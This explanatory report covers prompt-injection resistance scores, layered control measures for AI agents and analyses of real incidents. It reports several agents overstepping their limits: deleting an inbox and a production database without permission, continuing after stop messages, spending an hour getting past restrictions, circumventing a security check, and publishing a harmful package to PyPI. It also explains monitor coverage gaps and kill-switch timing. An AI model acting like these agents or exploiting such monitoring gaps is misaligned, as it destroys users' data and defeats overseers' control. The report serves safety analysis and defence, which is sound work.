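Testers also have to weigh resistance against usefulness. An agent that refuses to open any mail is immune to injection but can't do the job, so they measure how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack. Help Net Security describes a filter called PromptGuard that discards any email or document it flags as suspicious. Under one attack it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks. An office assistant with such a filter might discard the invoice along with the malicious text. PIPETTE didn't reduce task completion when there was no attack, as the trained model completed 64.95% of tasks and the original 61.86%.

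The result also depends on how hard the attacker tries. On AgentDojo, a 2024 test bed of everyday agent tasks, a fixed collection of ready-made attacks now succeeds less than 0.5% of the time against two small models with PIPETTE's training. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries broke into up to 10% of the 40 weak spots from the earlier experiment. Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist known attacks and still fail against new ones. In its own adaptive tests, attackers get many attempts, and some practise on the test situations beforehand. Real attackers usually don't know how their target works, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed.

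### What developers report

Much of the comparison between developers relies on Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. A large public competition in this kind of attack provided data for Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark that measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. OpenAI used it to test GPT-6 Astra, and Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

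| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic, quoted by Schneier |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic, quoted by Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic, quoted by Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic, quoted by Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol has two scores, seven points apart, and OpenAI published the worse one. OpenAI's figures come from 1,810 selected attacks from early 2026, and its GPT-6 Astra result is for a version with safeguards switched on. The two companies may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. Because the scores for a single model differ this much, the table can't be used to rank models from different developers when their scores are close. Opus 5's lead over GPT-6 Astra, for example, is also about seven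 points.

GPT-6 Astra did better in OpenAI's internal test, where it resisted 99.79% of injection attacks, up from 96.23%. That cuts the failure rate to about an eighteenth of what it was. However, the attacks came from GPT-Red, and OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra. The external result is therefore probably a better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

Both developers released newer models in November 2026, Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) a week before OpenAI (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons late that year. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best. Attackers succeeded against them within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's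 Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the choice of model can matter a great deal to a company that hasn't restricted its assistant's permissions.

One model's resistance can also vary with the kind of work it does. On an older Gray Swan benchmark of tool use, Mythos 5 had the best result Anthropic had seen, with 0.1% success for a single attempt and 4.8% for a hundred. Anthropic's adaptive tests of the same model gave much less even results:

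| Setting | Attempts per situation | Successful attempts: without / with safeguards | Situations with at least one success: without / with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 8 / 11 of 40 |
| Operating a computer screen | 200 | 0.82% / 0.46% | 4 / 3 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 29.7% / 6.5% | 71 / 25 of 129 |

The rows come from different attackers, so they don't show that browsers are inherently that much more dangerous. The attacker had practised on earlier models for the coding tests, and on the test situations themselves for the screen tests. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks, and Anthropic counted only those the model saw, so that a model wouldn't look safe just because it never reached the attack. The rise from 8 to 11 coding situations with safeguards is small enough to be chance.

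An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed a similar contrast. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts in a coding environment failed, while on a graphical interface the attacker's chance of success rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the 78.6% only to 57.1%. A company whose assistant pays through the bank's website therefore has little reason to be reassured by a good score in coding.

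After the browser results for Mythos 5, Anthropic built new safeguards, and no attack then succeeded in any of the 129 situations. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios either, but notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. If the situations are a fair sample, zero failures in 129 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Because Anthropic designed the Mythos 5 safeguards after seeing where the model had failed, the Mythos 5 result is stronger evidence of protection against attacks Anthropic already knew about than against new ones.

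## Control: limiting the harm when behaviour fails

Even a model that never follows instructions hidden in emails will sometimes propose an action its user would regret. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to free space on the shared drive by deleting old drafts. The assistant searches for files with "draft" in the name that nobody has opened for a year. It finds 4,000 and proposes to delete them all, including 300 signed contracts that still have "draft" in their names.

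The company's safeguards apply to the deletion in the same order whether the assistant cannot recognise a signed contract or tends to finish jobs without checking. The order is permissions, containment, approval, monitoring, a way to stop the agent, and backups.

### Permissions and containment

The company can decide in advance whether the assistant's login lets it delete files. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three folder settings for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. With the last setting, the assistant could file new invoices and correct old ones but could not delete any of the 4,000 files. It could still overwrite a contract with an empty page, so the drive would also have to keep earlier versions. The drawback is that the employee has to empty the folders herself.

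To set permissions well, the company has to know which jobs the assistant will do, and that list tends to grow. Someone grants a broad login for one unusual task and nobody withdraws it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had granted it blanket permissions for convenience. Auto mode, which uses a second model to approve actions, suspends these permissions when a user switches it on, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would skip the second model's check.

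How easily an assistant can be cut off also depends on whose login it uses. Cowork's isolated environment gets a limited credential for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own. An assistant that uses an employee's login is harder to cut off, because revoking that login locks the employee out too. Anthropic leaves open whether agents should have their own identities, and refers readers to a project on agent identity at NIST, the American standards body.

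Containment keeps an agent's actions inside a bounded environment. For example, the assistant could work on a copy of the drive, and the company could inspect the result before changing the original. If the real drive is inside the boundary, containment doesn't protect the contracts from damage, though it may stop the assistant from sending them elsewhere.

The company has to know every route out of the environment, including what each permitted connection allows. In one case that an outside researcher reported to Anthropic, files left Cowork through an internet address that Anthropic had approved. The filter checked the destination but not whose account would receive the files. Anthropic also found that well-tested standard components held up, while the parts it had built around them failed.

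Isolation can also make the agent harder for the company to monitor. Security software on an employee's computer can't see inside Cowork's environment, so administrators have to collect its logs afterwards instead of monitoring it live. But isolation also means the company can let the agent do more without asking permission. When Anthropic added a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%.

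### Approval before irreversible steps

If the assistant is allowed to delete files and can access the drive, the next safeguard is to require the employee's approval. She decided to clear out old drafts, but the assistant decided which files counted as old drafts. Anthropic found a similar division among people working with its coding agent, who make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A message that reads "Delete 4,000 files?" gives the employee almost no basis for a decision. She needs to see which files would be deleted, whether anyone has signed them and whether the company could recover them.

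Requiring human approval takes staff time and often fails because approving becomes a habit. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as the number grows. An employee who has approved forty sensible deletions this month will probably approve the next one out of habit.

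Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, though it notes that they may also have been doing harder work. Watching is much better suited to programming, where people can test code before they release it, than to payments, where the money may have gone by the time anyone interrupts.

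A company could require approval only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by other companies' software using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, so about eight actions in a thousand would need approval. But nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, and the share can be higher in other work. The office assistant makes eleven payments in the fifty rounds it needs for the week's invoices, so about 22% of its actions would need approval.

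In the same sample, 80% of calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, but it often marked human involvement where there was none and could not distinguish real actions from tests, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, where a person would find it hardest to check every step.

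Some developers use a second model to make the routine decisions. Auto mode's approver reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Version of the approver | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
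|---|---|---|
| Quick first check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then a closer look at anything it flags | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic uses the two-step version, which misses more overreaching actions but interrupts far less often. Its miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If ten in every 10,000 actions overreach, this version blocks about eight of them along with 40 harmless ones. Blocking the harmless ones is tolerable because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the work. A company whose assistant makes payments might still prefer the more cautious version.

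In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. The drafts example could easily produce this error, because the employee did ask for a deletion, though not of signed contracts. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who was reading each request carefully.

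Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure inconvenience, not how many harmful actions got through.

Approving steps one at a time can also miss harm that results from the whole sequence. The assistant might delete the 4,000 files in 200 batches of twenty, each looking like ordinary tidying. For this reason, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less. Capable models may also learn to evade oversight, so safety should not depend on any single check.

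### What share of harmful actions monitoring stops

A monitor examines what the agent is doing and raises an alert when something looks wrong. To recognise the deletion as a mistake, it needs the employee's request, the list of files and some idea of what the files contain. It costs computing power and staff time, and it may mean that more people or programs read private mail. A simple formula gives the share of harmful actions it stops:

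share stopped = coverage × detection × stopping in time

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that happen where the monitor is running. Detection is the share of those actions that the monitor flags, and stopping in time is the share of flagged actions that a person or system halts before the damage is done.

Suppose a monitor covers 50% of harmful actions and flags 90% of those, and the company stops 80% of the flagged actions in time. Of 100 harmful actions, the monitor covers 50 and flags 45, and the company stops 36 in time. The other 64 cause harm: 50 were unmonitored, the monitor missed five, and the company stopped nine too late. A supplier could truthfully advertise that this monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it covers, although the company stops only 36% of all harmful actions in time.

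| Factor improved | Share stopped after raising it by 0.1 | Share stopped if it were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (now 0.5) | 43.2% | 72% |
| Detection (now 0.9) | 40% | 40% |
| Stopping in time (now 0.8) | 40.5% | 45% |

Coverage is worth improving first here because it is the lowest of the three factors, and a given increase in one factor is multiplied by the other two. Cost can change the order, and so can a monitor that works less well in the places it newly covers. For example, if the company extends monitoring from the drive to the mailbox and detection in the mailbox is only 0.6, the share stopped rises to 60% instead of 72%.

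Gaps in monitoring coverage are easy to overlook because a monitor raises no alerts where it isn't running. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report in Spanish, explains that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began in tests where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour. More accurate monitors would have made no difference unless they also covered those tests.

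Detection is hard to measure for a similar reason, since nobody hears about the cases a monitor misses. OpenAI now sends a random 5% of the activity that its cheapest detectors don't flag to a more thorough reviewer. The company's bookkeeper could do the same on a small scale by reading twenty unflagged sessions a month.

### OpenAI's requirements of August 2026

Developers have to control agents during training and testing as well as in use. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, after the break-in, sets out stricter isolation and monitoring rules for the company's own research.

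Work that runs model-written or other untrusted code now needs a stronger sandbox. OpenAI also designed its networks so that a breach of one task or supporting service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. The strictest level applies to all cybersecurity work and to work with Astra or with models built for cybersecurity. Much of the work with Astra was still on hold in August while OpenAI moved it to environments that met the new standard.

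Monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any reasoning they can read. Two separate limits of 30 minutes follow:

1. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system's surfacing a concern.
2. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

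Uncertainty about an alert therefore leads to a pause. Without this rule, the agent might keep running for as long as people disagreed about the alert. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, which is slightly stronger than OpenAI's own wording.

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs with tools. From August, its rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, they required monitoring of every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026)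 reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal deployment that used tools and was training its most advanced models without live internet access.

The evidence that the new system works is encouraging but limited. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already knew about. A real case in September is better evidence. Within 15 minutes, the monitors flagged a model that had reached the internet during training, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

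### Stopping before the damage is done

An alert limits harm only when someone acts on it. In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for halting its research jobs. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each job gets a number, and every request it makes for a model's output carries that number. Before answering a request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue, and it refuses if a person or a monitor has told Control Room to stop the job.

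This takes at most 35 seconds from the moment the instruction arrives. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that this excludes the time needed to notice the problem and decide to intervene. It adds that OpenAI hasn't published independent tests, or figures on how often false alerts have stopped a job. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output. This is safer than letting them continue, but it means that one fault can halt a lot of legitimate research.

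Whether a stop comes in time depends on how fast the damage happens. Suppose the office assistant deletes ten files a second, so that all 4,000 are gone in 6 minutes 40 seconds. The table applies several response times to that deletion:

| Response | Time until the deletion stops | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate instruction, then 35 seconds to take effect | 35 seconds | 350 |
| Alert after two minutes, decision after one more, then 35 seconds | 3 minutes 35 seconds | 2,150 |
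| Alert after 15 minutes, review begins three minutes later | at least 18 minutes | all 4,000 |
| Both of OpenAI's 30-minute limits used in full | about an hour | all 4,000 |

The hour in the last row would have been ample in July, when more than 30 hours separated the escape from the breach, but it is useless for the shared drive. The same monitor and staff can therefore score close to 1 on stopping one kind of harm in time and 0 on another.

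The company can improve this factor without a faster monitor by limiting how fast the agent can do damage. If the drive allowed only one deletion a second, the company would lose 215 files instead of 2,150 in the 3 minutes 35 seconds it took to respond. However, an ordinary clean-up of 4,000 files would then take over an hour. The company could also hold payments until the end of the day, a delay most suppliers would never notice.

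A stop must also halt the software carrying out the agent's commands. Control Room cuts off a job's access to the model, but the job's other software can keep running. If the office assistant had used a single command to delete a whole folder, the file store would have kept deleting files after the model was stopped. The company also needs to be able to withdraw the assistant's login and cancel the command.

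A late stop can still be useful. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) observes that an agent may make a wrong decision worse by acting on it again. For example, an assistant that notices the missing contracts might create blank replacements or write to customers for new copies. Some stops are automatic. Auto mode halts the agent and asks the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and ends the session if there is no user to ask. Any stop may leave work half finished, so someone has to check what the assistant had already done, for example which invoices it had paid.

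### Restoring what was lost

With a good backup, the company can recover the contracts even if every earlier safeguard fails. It also needs a log of what the assistant deleted and when, so that it can restore only those files. If it backs up the drive every night and the assistant deletes the contracts at four in the afternoon, restoring the whole drive would erase that day's work. The company pays for the storage and for the time someone spends on the repair.

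The backup should be in a separate account that the assistant can't reach. Companies often keep it where the assistant's own login can delete it, and an assistant told to free up space might well choose a large folder of old copies. A second drive that mirrors the first doesn't solve this, since it copies the deletion too. The company should also practise restoring from the backup, and keep copies for longer than a loss is likely to go unnoticed. If a contract is deleted and nobody looks for it until a customer disputes it three months later, a backup that goes back 30 days will not contain it.

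Reliable recovery lets the company relax other safeguards. Auto mode allows Claude Code to edit files within a project without asking its approver, partly because version control records the changes for the user to review. The office assistant could have similar freedom on a drive with a tested backup.

The company may be unable to recover a payment, and a backup cannot recall an email that a stranger has read. For these actions, the company should put most of its effort into permissions and approval, which work before the action takes effect.

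### The same model in two companies

Two companies could run the same model with the same instructions, receive the same proposal to delete 4,000 files, and end the day very differently because their safeguards differ:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The assistant can only move files to a holding folder | It can delete anything on the drive |
| Approval | The employee sees a list that marks signed documents | She has switched approvals off |
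| Monitoring | Covers the drive and the mailbox | Covers only the mailbox |
| Backup | In a separate account | On the same drive, under the same login |
| Outcome | The contracts are in the holding folder | The contracts may be gone for good |

Both companies would get the same result from a capability or alignment test of the model. Anthropic similarly describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's oversight and the product's design.

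Anthropic's Claude Code relies partly on the user's approval, because most of its users are programmers who can judge a proposed command. Cowork's users usually can't, so Anthropic gave Cowork a stricter boundary that doesn't depend on their judgement. An approval step that protects a software team may therefore do little for an accounts department using the same model.

Control can also weaken within one company while the model stays the same, as employees switch off approvals or widen permissions, or a backup stops running. The company could test for this every few months. An employee could use the assistant's login to delete a folder of worthless files without warning colleagues, then time how long they take to notice, cut off the login and restore the folder.

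## Working out which of the three failed in real incidents

When an agent fails a test, the testers can run it again. After a real accident, the evidence is usually a log, a few screenshots and an account from somebody who has lost data or has a product to defend. People tend to stop at the first fault they find. A better method is to ask three questions about each incident, changing one thing at a time and leaving the rest as it was:

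1. Would a more reliable agent have prevented the harm? This agent has the same aims but makes fewer mistakes.
2. Would an agent that kept to its instructions have prevented it? This one is no more skilful, but it respects what people told it and the limits a sensible colleague would have understood.
3. Would tighter safeguards have prevented it, with the same agent inside them?

More than one answer can be yes. Suppose the office assistant reads the note about the disputed invoice, understands it and pays anyway, and nobody has to approve the payment. Better bookkeeping would have changed nothing, so the answer for capability is no. The answers for alignment and control are both yes, because either a better-aligned assistant or a required approval alone would have prevented the loss.

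The third question needs a restriction, because any company could prevent every accident by giving its agent no tools. A safeguard should count only if somebody could have named it beforehand and the agent could still have done its job with it in place. A "no" to either of the first two questions does not rule out the corresponding fault. If the assistant ignores the dispute and also types the wrong account number, correcting only one of these faults would not save the money, so both answers are no.

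Any answer about which of the three failed remains a guess until someone replays the incident with one thing changed. Nobody has published such a replay for the first two incidents below.

### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used the agent OpenClaw to sort her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in one of her inboxes and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began clearing the inbox without asking. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she sent it four messages, three of them telling it to stop, while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot.

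The screenshot also shows that the agent's rule was to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. Yue posted on 23 February, so the rule covered mail little more than a week old, not just months-old messages. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later reply in which the agent said it had trashed and archived hundreds of messages. Archived mail stays in the account, and mail services generally keep trashed messages for a while, so "deleted" probably overstates the damage.

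Yue blames compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and when a long session reaches that limit, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. She believes that her inbox was large enough to trigger this and that the summary left out her instruction to wait.

The agent's own statement is poor evidence about the cause, although it seems to contradict Yue. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had just restated the instruction and added that the agent had deleted mail without her approval, so a model with no other record of the instruction could have written the same reply. The cause depends on whether the instruction was still in the text the model was working from when the deletions began. Somebody with access to the software could check this by reading the summary that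 compaction produced. If the instruction is missing, Yue is right about what the agent had lost. Otherwise, the agent had the instruction and acted against it.

Even if compaction did drop the instruction, it may not be the whole explanation. Yue had tried to remove the instructions to be proactive from OpenClaw's settings. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told a commenter she might have missed one and hadn't worked that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. The software may have held her messages back until the agent finished its current work, which would be a fault in the stop mechanism. Or the model may have received them and continued, which would be a fault in the agent's behaviour. The screenshot doesn't show which happened.

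Yue had used the same workflow on a small "toy" inbox for weeks without trouble, and she said this had made her overconfident. To illustrate why that record didn't carry over, suppose the model can read 200,000 tokens at once and an average email takes 500. An inbox of 100 messages takes 50,000 tokens, so however often she repeats the job, compaction never happens and the instruction stays in place. An inbox of 5,000 messages takes 2.5 million tokens, so the software has to compact the text at least twelve times. If the instruction has a 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 54% chance of surviving twelve. More weeks on the small inbox would not have helped, because none of those runs included compaction, the step that may have failed. One run on a full-sized copy of the real inbox would have been more informative.

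If Yue's explanation is right, a more reliable system would have prevented the harm by retaining the instruction throughout a long job. Greater obedience would have helped only with the instructions the agent received, which may or may not have included her messages to stop. But an assistant asked only to look through an inbox should arguably have hesitated before a bulk deletion, even if nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

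The clearest of the three answers is that control failed. Yue wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with a login that only reads mail. With such a login, the agent could not have trashed anything, whether it lost the instruction or disobeyed it. The agent promised that it wouldn't happen again and wrote the rule into its memory file, but this is a weaker remedy because it depends on the software loading the file and the model following the rule.

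### A company database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database in about nine seconds. Some press reports confuse the companies involved. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as "operated by Anthropic", but Cursor is a separate company that was using Anthropic's model. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* distinguishes the two companies, as does *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the account by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, that the press reports rely on.

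| Company | Its part in the incident | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Owned the data and set the agent to work | Kept a powerful access token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup with another provider |
| Cursor | Made the agent software and its standing instructions | Blocked destructive actions in software as well as forbidding them in text |
| Anthropic | Made the model, Claude Opus 4.6 | Trained it to ask before deleting anything |
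| Railway | Hosted the database and its backups | Offered narrower tokens, a confirmation step and separate backups |

The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, where programmers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a login problem and, without being asked, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Crane writes that he didn't know the token also gave permission to delete production data. Railway required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so the deletion removed both the data and the backups.

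When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but it has the same weakness as the reply Yue received, because the model wrote it after seeing the result. Parts of it can be checked against the log, which should show whether anyone requested a deletion and whether the agent looked up how the volumes worked. The guess itself is harder to confirm unless the agent wrote it down before the deletion.

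If the agent did guess, a more reliable one would have found out that the deletion would affect production data. It might still have deleted a volume without permission, but one that held only test data. Crane stresses that he was using the best model on sale, which shows that paying for more capability wasn't enough. Capability could still have mattered, since a model that can finish long tasks still fails some short ones.

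The loss also wouldn't have happened if the agent had kept to its instructions. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break the rule if it is read very literally. But any programmer who had read the rule would have known to ask first, and alignment includes respecting implied limits like this one.

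A token limited to web addresses would also have stopped the deletion, as would a confirmation step that the agent couldn't complete. Crane asks for such a step because an agent can type "delete" into a box as easily as a person can. A separate backup wouldn't have prevented the deletion, but it would have limited the harm. A monitor that alerts a person wouldn't have helped, since nobody reads an alert and acts on it in nine seconds.

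According to Crane, Railway's chief executive replied that the deletion shouldn't have been possible and added, "We have evals for this." Evals can measure how often agents attempt something destructive in tests, but they don't stop an agent that attempts it in a customer's account. He seems to have answered a question about safeguards with evidence about behaviour.

The harm was real but probably less lasting than Crane's post suggests. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest backup he could use was three months old. That Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Mallett reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

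### OpenAI's long-running model, July 2026

Crane's agent caused its damage in a single step, whereas OpenAI describes a model whose problem was persistence. OpenAI built the model to work alone for very long periods and gave it to a limited number of staff. It was clearly capable, since it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. This persistence led to behaviour that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed.

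In one case, staff asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model followed those instead and spent about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have blocked it. This resembles prompt injection without an attacker, because the model put text it read while working ahead of its user's instructions. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but that couldn't undo the disclosure because other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

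In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it found a way round and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was avoiding the check. An honest mistake can't explain this, since the model had recognised the barrier.

On the first question, a less capable model would have caused less harm because it would have given up, but this model was also too weak at one skill. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training this model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Improving that skill therefore reduced behaviour that looked like misalignment, at least where the model had lost track of its instructions. The training would probably help less in cases like the second, where the model knew about the barrier.

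OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added the monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and where the monitor had intervened.

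OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. Some of those judgements look generous. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it had permission to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out. In another, the model connected without a good reason to other machines its user was running, and tried to reach some that belonged to colleagues. Low severity is a fair rating of the harm done in both cases, but a less fair rating of what the model tried to do.

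On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The same day, its investigators linked a break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's own agents. Both can be true because the new monitor covered staff use of one model, while the break-in came from internal tests without such monitoring.

### Claude in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic has studied its own incidents in much more depth, using replays that can separate the agent's behaviour from the effects of the faulty environment. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. The instructions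 also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model then accessed a real security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that it was working in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took these statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that description and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what it wrote.

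Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results the model had received during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence that way after only three of its actions, about 1% of the total. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the long session kept it from doing so.

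The altered-transcript test examined whether the model's stated belief affected its actions. Researchers restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, and edited the latest results to make the internet look either more real or more simulated. When the edits added signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

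If the model had acted only when it was unaware that the target might be real, it could have acted in at most 12% of those replays. Assuming that both percentages describe the same replays, the overlap is at least:

88% + 45% − 100% = 33%

In at least a third of the replays, the model acknowledged that its target might be real and acted anyway, which an honest mistake about its environment can't explain.

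The result doesn't show that the model wanted to harm anyone. In another version, the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have stopped when it was certain the host was live, but carried on when it was unsure. Anthropic calls this recklessness, and the word fits because the model should not have carried on without knowing.

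A second experiment tested how long a reminder lasts. The researchers inserted a message telling the model to touch only the systems named in its task:

| Model's turns between the reminder and the decision | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder at all | 0% |

The reminder was still in the text after three turns, but it had lost more than half its effect. This also matters for Yue's inbox, because even an instruction that survives compaction may be too far back to keep the agent following it.

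These replays have limits. They began partway through a session that already contained harmful or doubtful steps, which the model may have continued. A language model graded the model's behaviour, and in the longer replays another Claude model simulated the results of its later actions. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage, and the conclusion about recklessness depends mainly on such a comparison.

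The other three incidents had the same kind of faulty environment, but the models behaved differently in it:

| Model | What it wrote about its target | What the replays or the log showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Evidence of a long-established business had no effect. A notice forbidding access cut contact with the target from about 69% to 23% of replays |
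| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the whole internet | When it had a permitted way to give up, it did so in every replay within four turns of finding its assigned target offline |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Equipment belonging to the exercise | It tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work |

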